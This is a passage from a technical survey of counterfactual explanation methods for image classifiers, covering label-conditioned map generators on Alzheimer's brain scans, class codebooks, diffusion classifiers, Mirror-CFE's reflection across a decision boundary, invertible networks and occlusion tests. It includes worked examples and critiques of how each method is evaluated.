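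A good generator should return an empty map when the target is the label the classifier already gives. Oh and colleagues tested this on synthetic pictures of coloured objects, with colour as the class. The map from red to red was faint but not empty. Subtracting the map for the unchanged label from the map for the new one, as in $\Delta$, would remove changes that the generator makes regardless of the label.

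In *Learn-Explain-Reinforce*, Oh, Yoon and Suk (2021) developed the method further. The generator's loss there has five parts, where $F$ is the frozen classifier and $A$ is a discriminator:

| Part of the loss | Main formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | $\mathrm{CE}(t, F(\tilde{x}))$ | Results that the classifier doesn't label $t$ |
| Size of the map | $\lambda_1\lVert M_{x,t}\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert M_{x,t}\rVert_2$ | Large or widespread changes |
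| Cycle | $\lVert \tilde{x} + M_{\tilde{x},F(x)} - x\rVert_1$ | Changes that a second map can't undo |
| Adversarial | $(A(\tilde{x})-1)^2$ | Results that don't look real |
| Total variation | Differences between neighbouring points of $\tilde{x}$ | Rough, noisy results |

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier gives the target class a high probability. The 2020 version has the same parts except total variation. In the cycle part, the generator receives the changed image and the classifier's original output, and has to restore the original image.

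The discriminator does not receive the label, so its feedback can help the generator make brain scans that look real, but not ones that look diseased. The generator has to learn what "diseased" means from the frozen classifier, mainly through the classification part. When Oh and colleagues removed that part from the 2020 version, the agreement between their brain maps and a reference, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.364 to 0.066. Removing the cycle part reduced it only to 0.279, and removing the limit on the map's size reduced it to 0.267.

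Oh and colleagues limit the size of the map partly because large changes would destroy the identity of the input, a problem they relate to adversarial attacks. However, adversarial examples are themselves small changes, so a penalty on size alone would favour them. Only the other parts, chiefly the discriminator and the smoothness penalty, discourage maps of barely visible noise.

### What the brain maps agree with

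Both papers apply the method to three-dimensional brain scans from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. The 2021 version uses 1,538 scans, one per person: 431 of people with normal cognition, 748 of people with mild cognitive impairment, which can precede Alzheimer's, and 359 of people with the disease. A single generator can produce maps from any of the three groups to any other, or to a mixed target, such as 30% normal and 70% impaired. Adding the map from normal to impaired to the map from impaired to Alzheimer's gave roughly the map from normal to Alzheimer's.

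To evaluate the maps, Oh and colleagues used 12 people who had normal cognition at their first scan and later developed the disease. Subtracting one scan from the other shows how each brain had really changed. The table gives the correlation between these real changes and the maps in the 2021 paper:

| Method | From Alzheimer's to normal | From normal to Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.006 | 0.005 |
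| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.239 | 0.204 |
| VAGAN | 0.317 | 0.298 |
| Learn-Explain-Reinforce | 0.366 | 0.312 |

The 2020 version had scored 0.364 and 0.201. The new maps showed the enlarged fluid-filled ventricles and the thinning of the cortex that doctors associate with the disease. In the 2021 paper's main example, the map from VAGAN, an earlier map generator, did not show the changes in the cortex.

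The comparison with saliency maps is not entirely fair. Grad-CAM doesn't predict how the tissue would change, so there is no reason to expect it to match such a difference image. The scores of Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and VAGAN are also identical to three decimals in both papers, although the 2020 paper explains the SonoNet-16 network and the 2021 paper mainly explains a ResNet-18. The 2021 paper apparently reused the earlier scores, in which case its table mixes explanations of different classifiers.

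More importantly, the reference shows how the disease progressed, together with some ordinary ageing between the scans, rather than how the classifier works. If the classifier had relied on an irrelevant difference between scanners, a map that correctly showed this would score badly, and a map of the textbook signs of Alzheimer's would score well even though the classifier hadn't used them. The ResNet-18 was also not especially good at the task. It labelled 58.0% of the scans correctly, while always answering "mild cognitive impairment" would have been right for 48.6% of all the scans.

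VAGAN's scores show the same problem. Oh and colleagues object in the 2021 paper that VAGAN generates images of another class and doesn't explain a classifier's decision. Yet it scored 0.317 and 0.298, not far below the method that does explain one. A generator can evidently achieve much of the agreement by modeling what the disease looks like, even without information about the classifier.

The later paper also uses the explanations to train the classifier. It combines the map towards normal with the map towards Alzheimer's and trains added attention modules to emphasise the regions that stand out in either. This raised accuracy on the three groups from 58.0% to 67.2%, while retraining on the label-changed scans as extra examples raised it only to 58.8%. The gain from the attention modules suggests that the maps mark regions that matter for the diagnosis. However, new maps then explain a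 classifier that was trained to attend to the regions highlighted in earlier maps, so the maps and the classifier agree partly because of that training.

### A codebook for each class

Another way to switch the label is to restrict what the decoder can draw with. Paissan, Subakan and Ravanelli (2023), in *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization*, divide a list of learned vectors, the codebook, equally among the classes. A small trainable layer first adapts the frozen classifier's representation to give a vector $h'_{i,j}$ at each position of the grid. The method then looks only at the vectors $D^{c}_k$ that belong to class $c$ and finds the closest:

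$$k^*_{i,j} = \arg\min_k \|h'_{i,j} - D^{c}_k\|$$

The decoder receives the chosen codebook vectors in place of the originals. For small black-and-white images, the grid has 4 by 4 positions and the codebook has 256 vectors, or about 25 per class. Choosing one of 25 vectors at each of 16 positions takes about 74 bits. This is very little compared with the 2,048 numbers in the classifier's layer, so most of the detail specific to one image can't reach the decoder.

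Paissan and colleagues normally use the codebook of the class that the classifier predicted. If they used another class's codebook, the adapted representation would stay the same, but each position would receive the nearest vector from the new codebook. For example, if the vector at one position is $(0.9, 0.2)$ and the codebook for 9 contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the method picks $(1, 0)$, at a distance of 0.22. If the codebook for 7 contains $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-1, 0)$, it picks $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a distance of 0.5. Comparing the two decoded pictures would show how the classifier's features look when represented with the codebook for 9 and with the codebook for 7.

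A nearest vector always exists, however far away it is. The decoder would therefore draw a 7 even from the features of a boot, and the picture would not show how poor the match was. Reporting the distances alongside the picture would help. In the example, the features fit the vocabulary of 9s better than that of 7s.

For MNIST and for Quickdraw, a collection of simple sketches, the method also multiplies the decoder's output by the input. This can remove strokes, so changing the label of an 8 to 3 could erase the left side of its loops, but it cannot add the strokes needed to turn a 3 into an 8. For Fashion-MNIST, the explanation is the decoder's output itself, so a new label could also add parts.

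Paissan and colleagues come closest to changing the label in a preliminary experiment on large images containing up to two digits. The classifier could give two labels, and the method produced a separate mask for each. For example, in an image of a 3 and a 6, one mask marked the 3 and the other marked the 6. But both digits were present, so the experiment doesn't show what the codebook of an absent class would produce. The experiment also needed an extra loss term that used the classifier to keep the two masks apart.

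For the predicted class, Paissan and colleagues measured how often the classifier gives the explanation the same label as the original image. They compared their method with L2I, which builds explanations from a learned set of components, and with Grad-CAM:

| Images | Class codebooks | L2I | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% | 96.6% | 23.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.3% | 68.3% | 22.9% |
| Quickdraw | 60.9% | 26.0% | 11.3% |

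The low figures for Grad-CAM are unsurprising, because heat maps don't look like digits and the classifier has never learned to label them. The 60.9% for Quickdraw is more informative, because it means that the classifier gives the explanation of its own decision a different label in almost four out of ten cases.

On overlapping digits, people rated the explanations 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.4 for L2I. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, 23 participants gave them 3.6 and Grad-CAM 2.5. But the higher-rated explanations didn't make participants better at naming the class. They were right 86.1% of the time with class codebooks and 88.0% with Grad-CAM. Paissan and colleagues suggest that this is because their method removes more of the background, which leaves fewer clues.

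The decoder's training targets further weaken the link to the classifier. For black-and-white images, the decoder learns to reproduce the training images. For photographs, it learns to reproduce outlines of the object, which Paissan and colleagues obtained from a separate segmentation model, SAM. If the classifier recognised canoes by the water around them, a decoder trained on these outlines would still learn to mark the canoe. Some of the outlines were also wrong. Those for "bathing cap" sometimes included parts of the body, and some for "paddle" contained no paddle.

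### When comparing reconstructions is the decision

In the methods so far, the label-changed picture comes after the decision. A diffusion classifier makes its decision by comparing reconstructions under different labels. Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, applied this idea, which others had developed for everyday photographs, to chest X-rays and skin lesions. The procedure has four steps:

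1. Add random noise $\epsilon_k$ to the image $x$ at a randomly chosen strength, which gives $z_k$.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image from $z_k$ once for each label $c$. The estimate is $\hat{x}(z_k, c)$.
3. Record the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}(z_k, c)\|^2$ for each label.
4. Repeat with new noise, and choose the label that does best overall.

The image, the noise and the model stay fixed within each comparison, and only the label changes. For two labels $a$ and $b$, the difference between the errors is a sum over all pixels $i$:

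$$E_b - E_a = \sum_i \Big[(x_i - \hat{x}_{b,i})^2 - (x_i - \hat{x}_{a,i})^2\Big]$$

If the sum is positive, the comparison favours $a$. For a pixel with the value 0.8 that the model estimates as 0.7 under $a$ and 0.3 under $b$, the term is $0.25 - 0.01 = 0.24$. Where the two estimates agree, the term is zero. In a model that works directly on pixels, a map of these terms would account for the comparison exactly, unlike a saliency map for an ordinary classifier. The difference between the two pictures alone doesn't show which of them is closer to the input.

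Earlier diffusion classifiers average the errors over all the repetitions. Favero and colleagues instead take a vote, counting the comparisons in which each label has the lower error. Suppose the errors for $a$ and $b$ are 1.0 and 1.2 in one comparison, 1.1 and 1.3 in the next, and 9.0 and 8.0 in a third with much stronger noise. The average error is lower for $b$ because the third comparison outweighs the other two, but $a$ wins the vote by two to one. Voting improved the results on the X-rays, especially with many repetitions.

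Favero and colleagues used balanced sets of 20,404 X-rays, with or without fluid around the lungs, and 10,212 skin images, with or without melanoma. They kept a tenth of each set for testing and made 501 comparisons per image:

| Model | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ordinary classifier) | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| Swin-B (ordinary classifier) | 86.1% | 95.9% |
| Diffusion model, UNet | 84.5% | 91.8% |
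| Diffusion model, transformer | 86.1% | 90.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, further trained on these images | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, not further trained | 48.8% | 39.7% |

The diffusion classifiers performed almost as well as the ordinary ones on skin lesions but clearly worse than ResNet-50 on X-rays. Without further training, Stable Diffusion did no better than chance, so a model has to learn what the labels look like before comparing them is useful. The share of votes also indicates how certain the result is. When Favero and colleagues set aside the least certain 45% of cases, the retrained Stable Diffusion was right on 95% of the remaining X-rays and all the remaining skin images.

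The pictures they present as explanations are not the reconstructions that decide the label. To make them, they add a moderate amount of noise to the image and remove it in 256 steps under the other label, with guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the label. At each step, the model computes one estimate with the label and another without it ($\varnothing$), and moves beyond the first, away from the second:

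$$\tilde{x}(z, c) = (1+w)\,\hat{x}(z, c) - w\,\hat{x}(z, \varnothing)$$

Favero and colleagues set $w$ to 7.5. The estimates for two labels from the same noisy image $z$ then differ by 8.5 times as much as they would without guidance, because the part without a label cancels out. The decision uses no guidance and compares single estimates, whereas a reconstruction is the result of 256 steps. In one example, a malignant lesion changes colour and intensity under the label "healthy". This shows what the model associates with healthy skin, but the change could be far larger than the difference that determined the decision. A map of the error terms would explain the decision more faithfully.

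The choice of noise levels also affects which differences count toward the decision. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), a study of bias in these classifiers, spreads its comparisons evenly over all noise levels for most tasks, but uses only the noisiest fifth when the label concerns an attribute. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes a variant that weights errors on the main object more heavily, since background errors are less informative about the class. An explanation for one of these variants has to use the same weights as the classifier.

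Computing time limits the approach to tasks with few classes. One image takes 3.72 seconds on an A100 graphics processor with two labels and 501 comparisons. At that rate, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would take about half an hour per image. The method also explains only the diffusion model's own decisions, so it can't show why a hospital's existing ResNet labelled an X-ray as it did, even when both models give the same label.

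### Where the new class comes from

When a decoder draws a convincing 9 after being told "9", it may have learned what a 9 looks like from its own training images and not from the classifier. With squared error, the best output is again an average, now over the images that share both the representation $\phi$ and the label $c$:

$$\hat{f}(\phi, c) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid \phi, c\,]$$

Suppose the classifier has learned nothing and gives every image the same $\phi$. The formula then reduces to $\mathbb{E}[x \mid c]$, the average image of the class. Switching the label from 7 to 9 changes the reconstruction from the average 7 to the average 9. The difference between these two images looks like a sensible explanation of the classifier's decision, even though the classifier cannot distinguish 7s from 9s.

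If $\phi$ already determines the class, as it nearly does in the late layers of an accurate classifier, the label adds no information during training, so the decoder can learn to ignore it. Switching the label then changes nothing. No training image combines the representation of a 7 with the label 9, so the training data don't determine what the decoder should draw for that combination, and the output depends on how the network happens to generalise.

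To see how the four methods differ, suppose that every 9 in the training set has a small mark in one corner and that the classifier relies only on this mark. A decoder that receives the label directly and learns only to reproduce images will draw a 9 with a loop, a stem and the mark. The reader would see three differences between a 7 and a 9, but the classifier uses only the mark.

The map generator of Oh and colleagues is more likely to find the mark, because it learns what the label means from the classifier, and adding the mark is the smallest visible change that produces the desired answer. With class codebooks, the loop would appear, because the decoder is trained to reproduce whole digits. A capsule network's slot for 9 would contain more than the mark, since the decoder's error also trains the slot. The weights attached to that slot could also supply the typical shape of a 9. Hu and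 Liu observe that masking gives the decoder class information indirectly, so they give it only the 16 numbers of the chosen class, without their position among the 160. All classes then share the same weights, and the decoder has to recognise the class from the numbers themselves.

A diffusion classifier also serves as the decoder, so whatever it draws is something it has learned. A mark of a few pixels would contribute little to its error, which is summed over the whole image. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) makes the related argument that such classifiers avoid relying on a single convenient cue because they have to model the entire input. Giving small marks little weight is a disadvantage when the decisive sign is small, such as a fine line on an X-ray.

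In newer methods, a diffusion model keeps the image looking natural while a separate classifier steers it toward the target class, so the diffusion model no longer receives that class as a label. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two such methods, DiME and DVCE. Ordinary classifiers respond unreliably to the noisy images halfway through generation. DiME therefore estimates a clean image at every step and steers by the classifier's loss on that estimate, which takes around 1,800 steps per picture. DVCE steers by the classifier's gradient in a single run and filters the gradient to keep it stable.

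When a decoder receives the label, one can measure how much the label contributes by training a second decoder of the same design. The second decoder receives the label and the representations of an untrained classifier, which reflect no learning about classes. If both decoders add the same loop when the label changes from 7 to 9, the loop is not evidence about the trained classifier. If the trained classifier's decoder is the only one to add the corner mark, or places it more reliably than the other decoder, the mark probably comes from what that classifier learned.

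## Moving the representation across the decision boundary

A decoder that receives the target class as a label can use its own training images to produce that class, regardless of what the classifier has learned. Mirror-CFE (for "counterfactual explanation"), the method in *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by giving the decoder no label. It changes the classifier's representation until the classifier's last layer favours the target class, then decodes the result. The frozen classifier's weights determine the direction and size of the change. For the 9 misread as a 7, the change would run from 7 to 9.

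### Projection and reflection

The last layer of most image classifiers is linear. From the representation $\phi$ just before it, it computes each logit as $z_c = w_c^\top\phi + b_c$. For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, only the difference between their logits matters:

$$g(\phi) = z_t - z_s = w^\top\phi + b, \qquad w = w_t - w_s, \quad b = b_t - b_s$$

If the score $g$ is negative, the classifier favors the source class. The boundary, where $g = 0$, is a line if $\phi$ has two numbers and a plane if it has three. Chowdhury and colleagues reflect $\phi$ across this boundary.

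The shortest route to the boundary runs along $w$, because any movement at right angles to $w$ adds distance without changing the score. Adding $a\,w$ to the representation raises the score by $a\|w\|^2$, so $a = -g(\phi)/\|w\|^2$ brings it to zero. This gives the projection onto the boundary. Going twice as far gives the reflection, where the score has its original size and the opposite sign. A step factor $k$ covers the whole path:

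$$\phi_k = \phi - 2k\,\frac{g(\phi)}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad g(\phi_k) = (1-2k)\,g(\phi)$$

The original representation has $k = 0$, the projection $k = 0.5$ and the reflection $k = 1$.

For example, if $\phi = (1, 2)$, $w = (3, -4)$ and $b = 0$, the score is $g = 3 - 8 = -5$, and $\|w\|^2 = 25$. The projection is $(1, 2) + \tfrac{5}{25}(3, -4) = (1.6, 1.2)$, with a score of $4.8 - 4.8 = 0$. The reflection is $(2.2, 0.4)$, with a score of $6.6 - 1.6 = 5$. If only these two classes are compared, the probability of the target is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, which is 0.007 for the original representation, 0.5 for the projection and 0.993 for the reflection.

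Chowdhury and colleagues' printed equation divides by the length of $w$ only once, so it gives the reflection only if that length is 1. In the example, where the length is 5, it would put the "projection" at $(4, -2)$, with a score of 20, and the "reflection" at $(7, -6)$, with a score of 45. If the length were below 0.5, even $k = 1$ would not reach the boundary. They describe $k = 0.5$ as the point of equal probability, so this is probably a slip in the notation.

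*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also uses the general formula, to make adversarial examples. It applies the formula to pixels. A network's output is not linear in the pixels, so the method has to approximate the boundary and repeat the step several times. At the last layer the formula is exact. Whether people can see the resulting change depends on the decoder.

### Other classes and empty regions

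With more than two classes, reflecting the representation across the boundary between the source and target classes can place it in a third class. Suppose that the weights in the example are $(0, 4)$ for the source, $(3, 0)$ for the target and $(4, -2)$ for a third class, with no biases. At $(1, 2)$, the logits are 8, 3 and 0. At the reflection, they are 1.6, 6.6 and 8.0. The target's logit is now 5 higher than the source's, but the third class has the highest logit, and the target's probability is only about 0.20.

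Chowdhury and colleagues therefore start from the reflection and search for a representation whose logits are the original ones with source and target swapped, here 3, 8 and 0. The steps then follow the straight line to this new point. Halfway along, source and target are equally likely, but each has a probability below 0.5 because the other classes also have some probability. A representation of two numbers cannot produce every combination of three logits, but ResNet-18's representation has 512 numbers and MNIST has only ten classes, so an exact solution normally exists. The nearest such solution could be computed directly with linear algebra. On MNIST, the multi-class version produced less realistic pictures than the two-class version, with an FID of 6.94 against 3.20, and most of the published results use the two-class version.

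The user chooses the target class. The class with the second-highest logit does not always have the closest boundary, because the distance to a boundary is the logit gap divided by the length of $w$. For example, a class with a gap of 5 and a $w$ of length 5 has its boundary at distance 1, which is closer than the distance of 2 for a class with a gap of 4 and a $w$ of length 2.

A representation on the target class's side of the boundary can still be far from any real example of that class. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to the representations from several frozen encoders that would change the classifier's decision. They measured how far each representation lay from its 20th-nearest real neighbour in the target class. Some searches crossed the boundary but ended where such neighbours were scarce. They also kept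 the encoder fixed and retrained only the linear layer on top. Accuracy hardly changed, but the outcomes of the searches did, so two almost equally accurate last layers can lead to different counterfactuals for the same image.

Mirror-CFE's formula has no term that keeps $\phi_k$ near real examples. In a standard ResNet, the numbers in the last representation are averages of non-negative values, so no image can make them negative, but a large enough step can. In t-SNE plots by Chowdhury and colleagues, the reflections for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST fall inside the clusters of the target class. But t-SNE distorts distances, so measuring the distance to real neighbours, as Gemou and colleagues do, would be a stronger check.

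### Five losses for a picture with no original

The decoder $G$ can learn to reproduce a real image from its representation, but a moved representation has no correct image to reproduce. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train $G$ with five losses that restrict what it can generate. $F$ denotes the part of the frozen classifier that computes the representation.

The reconstruction loss, $|x - G(F(x))|$, covers the case $k = 0$. Without it, the decoder could replace the input with another member of the same class. The classification loss compares the probabilities that the classifier gives to the decoded picture with those that its last layer computes from $\phi_k$. It penalizes pictures with the wrong label or the wrong confidence. For example, if the representation corresponds to a target probability of 0.6, it penalizes a picture that scores 0.95, whereas the more common cross-entropy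 loss would reward it.

Many representations give the same probabilities, so a picture could pass this test while showing features other than the intended ones. The feature reconstruction loss, $\|\phi_k - F(G(\phi_k))\|$, rules this out by comparing the representations themselves. The adversarial loss uses a discriminator to penalize pictures that don't look real.

All four losses would still accept an adversarial example. Chowdhury and colleagues got such pictures when they added a common penalty on the pixel difference from the source. Their triangulation loss replaces this penalty with a rule about distances. For a real image $x_t$ of the target class, with representation $\phi_t$, they want

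$$\frac{|x_k - x_t|}{|x_s - x_k|} \approx \frac{\|\phi_k - \phi_t\|}{\|\phi_s - \phi_k\|} = \beta$$

where $x_s$ and $\phi_s$ are the source image and its representation, and $x_k$ is the decoded picture. Suppose that $\beta = 3$ and that the decoded picture differs from the target image by 30 units. It should then differ from the source by 10, and with the tolerance of 20% that they use, anything from 8 to 12 incurs no penalty. A picture with invisible noise might differ by only 1, which is too little. Before the boundary, the same rule applies with other images of the source class in place of $x_t$.

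However, pixel distances don't have to match distances between representations. Moving a digit sideways changes many pixels but may hardly affect the representation. There is also little evidence that this loss matters. When Chowdhury and colleagues removed it on Fashion-MNIST, the average pixel change fell from 0.251 to 0.248 at the reflection and from 0.127 to 0.115 for smaller steps. If the loss were what kept the decoder from making invisible edits, removing it would probably have caused a larger drop.

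### A second route for fine detail

The plain decoder worked well on 28-by-28-pixel images of digits and clothes, but on larger images its pictures were blurry or looked artificial. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the classifier's representation had not captured the fine detail. This is plausible because the classifiers compress larger images much more. ResNet-18 turns the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit into 512 numbers, while ResNet-50 turns the 150,528 values of a portrait from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, into 2,048. ResNet-50 also averages over all positions, which discards the arrangement of the features. But the researchers trained no reference autoencoder, so one can't tell how much of the blur came from the decoder.

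Chowdhury and colleagues added skip connections to restore the detail. These connections carry feature grids from earlier layers of the classifier directly to the decoder. The grids still contain textures and edges, but they also come from the unchanged input, so passing them on unedited kept the pictures close to the originals. The classifier assigned only 3% of those pictures to the target class.

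A controller therefore edits each early grid before it reaches the decoder. A small network combines the grid $f_s$ with the moved last-layer features to produce an edited grid $u$. A mask $M$ then determines where the edits apply:

$$f' = (1 - M)\,f_s + M\,u$$

The mask covers the positions that a class activation map (the forerunner of Grad-CAM) marks as important for the source or the target class. The original features pass through everywhere else. Without the mask, the edits spread across the whole face.

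Chowdhury and colleagues call the method faithful partly because the classifier is its only encoder. With skip connections, the classifier is still the only encoder, but the picture no longer comes from the representation alone. The early layers affect the decision only through the representation, but they also affect the picture directly. Sharp eyelashes in the result show that an early layer held them, though the last layer may have lost them. These pictures therefore can't show what the classifier discarded. The difference between the source and the result is better evidence, since both use the same early grids, but where that difference appears depends on the mask.

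The last layer also discards position by averaging each feature over the image. If a feature has the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 at four positions, its average is 1. Changing the values to 1, 1, 1 and 5 or to 0, 0, 0 and 8 raises the average to 2, and the last layer's output is the same either way. Mirror-CFE always adds the same amount at every position. If a mouth then opens in the right place, that place came from the mask and what the decoder learned about faces, not from the moved representation.

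Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, divide the work in a similar way. They edit the representation produced by a frozen encoder such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with texts, and decode the result with a diffusion model. They preserve background and texture with a separate code, obtained by running the diffusion process backwards on the original image. Because the method involves no search, it produced about 64 counterfactuals per second on simple synthetic images, compared with 0.02 for DiME.

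Instead of taking the shortest route, Bender and Morik can move along one chosen component $v$ at a time. For a linear classifier without a bias, the step

$$-\frac{2\,w^\top\phi}{w^\top v}\,v$$

reverses the score exactly. In the worked example, changing only the first number gives about $(4.33, 2)$, and changing only the second gives $(1, -0.5)$. Both have a score of 5. The steps have lengths of 3.3 and 2.5, compared with 2 for the reflection, but each shows the effect of a single component. If the classifier is a separate network, Bender and Morik first fit a linear model that imitates it on CLIP's representations. The components are then steps across the imitation's boundary, which may differ from the classifier's own.

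### Reading the steps from source to target

Chowdhury and colleagues decode at many values of $k$ to produce an animation of the source turning into the target class. The score changes at a constant rate as $k$ increases, but the probability changes fastest near the middle. In the worked example, the probability rises from 0.27 at $k = 0.4$ to 0.73 at $k = 0.6$, so almost half of the change happens in the middle fifth of the path. The change is more abrupt when the classifier is more confident at the start. With a starting score of −15, the probability would rise from 0.05 to 0.95 over the same fifth.

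Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that changes early in the transition show the most critical differences between the two classes, while late ones are "good to have". In their digit examples, the first picture past the boundary differs from the source by small edits to the strokes. A T-shirt changing into a pullover gains sleeves. But for the other two pairs of clothes, and for blood cells, they describe the first picture past the boundary as an adversarial example, meaning that people can't see the change that flipped the decision. Clear changes appear only at larger values of $k$.

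The geometry also does little to support this reading. The representation moves in a straight line, so each of its numbers changes at a constant rate and contributes a fixed share of the change in score at every step. The order in which features change therefore comes from the decoder and the mask, not from the classifier's last layer. The mask grows with $k$, which lets larger areas change later. An early change may just be one that the decoder makes in response to a small shift in the representation.

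The transitions are more useful for examining errors, with the true class as the target. Chowdhury and colleagues include several such cases in their published animations. In one, the classifier labelled a checked coat as a shirt, and the checks disappear as the representation moves towards "coat". Many shirts in Fashion-MNIST are checked, so the pattern is a plausible cause of the error, which one could test by removing it from the original image. In another, the classifier read a 4 as a 9. The top of the digit bends upwards near $k = 0.8$, and the classifier's confidence in a 4 then rises sharply. The moved representation had already crossed the boundary at $k = 0.5$, which suggests that the decoded image changed later than the representation in this case, although on average the intended and actual confidences differed by less than 3 percentage points.

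### Networks that run backwards

Mirror-CFE needs a trained decoder because many images can share a representation. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, used a classifier whose layers can run backwards. Each block splits its input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$y_1 = x_2 + F(x_1), \quad y_2 = x_1 \qquad\text{with the inverse}\qquad x_1 = y_2, \quad x_2 = y_1 - F(y_2)$$

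$F$ can be any small network whose output has the same size as its input, even if it isn't invertible. If $F$ squares its input, the block turns $(3, 5)$ into $(14, 3)$, and running it backwards gives 3 and $14 - 9 = 5$. Ordinary pooling would lose information, so Zhuang and colleagues use a wavelet transform, which rearranges each grid into four grids of half the width and height.

The network loses information only at the end, where it averages features over positions and applies a linear layer. Both steps are linear, so the decision boundary is flat in the space of feature grids. Zhuang and colleagues project the grid onto this boundary and run the network backwards to get an input that lies on it. The projection shifts a feature by the same amount at every position, because the average weights all positions equally. Mirror-CFE makes the same uniform shift, but the resulting grid may be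 one that no image could produce. In an invertible network, every grid has a matching input, at least in theory.

Zhuang and colleagues used an MNIST classifier that was over 99% accurate. The left half of an 8 fades as it moves toward the boundary with 3, and a line appears at the bottom of a 7 as it moves toward the boundary with 2. That line must come from the classifier, because no decoder could have added it from what it learned about digits. This is a clear advantage over Mirror-CFE, though they show only four examples. An exact input may also look unnatural, and its pixel values may fall outside the valid range.

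Because the network is invertible, it returns a perfect copy of the original image no matter what its last layer ignores, so the copy can't show what the classifier has discarded. The method also works only for networks built to be invertible, so it can't explain an existing ResNet.

Zhuang and colleagues stop at the boundary, where the picture is halfway between two classes. Hvilshøj, Assent and Iosifidis (2021), in *ECINN*, point out that a picture halfway between a cat and a dog may not show how the ears should change. They therefore produce a "tipping-point" counterfactual on the boundary and a "convincing" one well beyond it. They move the representation in the direction from the source class's average representation to the target class's. They expect background and orientation to cancel out in these averages, leaving only what distinguishes the classes.

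The approach also works on data that aren't pictures. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible Network for Classification and Biomarker Selection for ASD*, used 19,900 correlations between the activity of brain regions to classify 1,035 people as having autism spectrum disorder (ASD) or not, with 71% accuracy. For the three most important correlations, the two groups' measured values overlapped, but the differences between each input and its boundary point separated the groups. This separation is less impressive than it seems, because in the feature space the difference between an input and its projection onto the boundary is the classifier's score multiplied by a fixed vector, so the signs of its components already encode the classifier's decision.

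Rounding errors can also make an exact inverse fail. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020), Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues tested Glow, an invertible image generator trained on CIFAR-10. Its inverse produced infinite values for every image of random noise and for 25% to 39% of the images in three other collections. They also prove that blocks that only add, like those Zhuang and colleagues use, are more stable than blocks that also multiply, like Glow's. Zhuang and colleagues report an inversion error of about $10^{-6}$ for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, but they measured it on the features of real images, not on boundary points. Running each reconstructed input forwards through the network would show whether it lies on the boundary.

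Cao, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation*, combine an invertible network with a decoder. An ordinary encoder compresses a photograph of a galaxy into numbers, and the invertible network maps some of them to a space where each class has its own cluster. To make a counterfactual, they move the galaxy towards another cluster, run the invertible network backwards and decode the result. The encoder loses the fine structure of spiral arms, so counterfactuals between different kinds of spiral look almost the same. To keep the rest of the picture sharp, Cao and colleagues add the difference between the moved and unmoved reconstructions to the original photograph. This avoids skip connections, but as with the maps of Oh and colleagues, the sharp detail comes from the photograph itself.

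## Perturbing the input or the representation

If a reconstruction reflects what a classifier relies on, removing that evidence from the input should change the reconstruction, while removing other parts should leave it much the same. Someone who suspects that a heavy dot made the classifier read a 9 as a 7 could erase the dot, decode the digit again and see whether the new reconstruction shows the closed loop of a 9. One can also change a few numbers in the representation instead and see which part of the reconstruction changes. Both tests assume that the reconstruction and the decision change together, but in some experiments only one of them does.

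### Hiding a square of the image

Schneider and Vlachos tested the input side with the decoders they had trained on frozen classifiers. They covered part of each 32 by 32 image with a grey square of 12 by 12 pixels, in the average shade of the training images. The square could take 16 positions, each hiding 14% of the image. For every position, they decoded the covered image and compared the result with the reconstruction of the uncovered one. If $O$ is the set of hidden pixels, $\hat{x}$ the normal reconstruction and $\hat{x}^{occ}$ the reconstruction of the covered image, the relevance of the square is

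$$R(O) = \sum_{i \in O} \big(\hat{x}^{occ}_i - \hat{x}_i\big)^2$$

For Grad-CAM, Schneider and Vlachos added up the heat map's values inside each square. Each method then had a most relevant and a least relevant square for every image. They hid one or the other and measured the classifier's accuracy. With a good method, accuracy should be low when the most relevant square is hidden and high when the least relevant one is hidden. Random choices would make the two accuracies equal.

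Each cell gives the accuracy with the most relevant square hidden, then with the least relevant square hidden. The paper labels the CIFAR results "CIFAR-10", but its set-up describes only CIFAR-100, and the low accuracies also fit CIFAR-100.

| Data, layer counted from the output | VGG, ClaDec | VGG, Grad-CAM | ResNet, ClaDec | ResNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, last | 0.772 / 0.993 | 0.914 / 0.914 | 0.548 / 0.877 | 0.757 / 0.774 |
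| MNIST, 3rd | 0.760 / 0.994 | 0.989 / 0.988 | 0.573 / 0.824 | 0.523 / 0.809 |
| MNIST, 5th | 0.766 / 0.994 | 0.858 / 0.947 | 0.509 / 0.773 | 0.564 / 0.566 |
| Fashion-MNIST, last | 0.783 / 0.907 | 0.859 / 0.859 | 0.814 / 0.914 | 0.875 / 0.912 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3rd | 0.771 / 0.906 | 0.878 / 0.882 | 0.876 / 0.887 | 0.874 / 0.893 |
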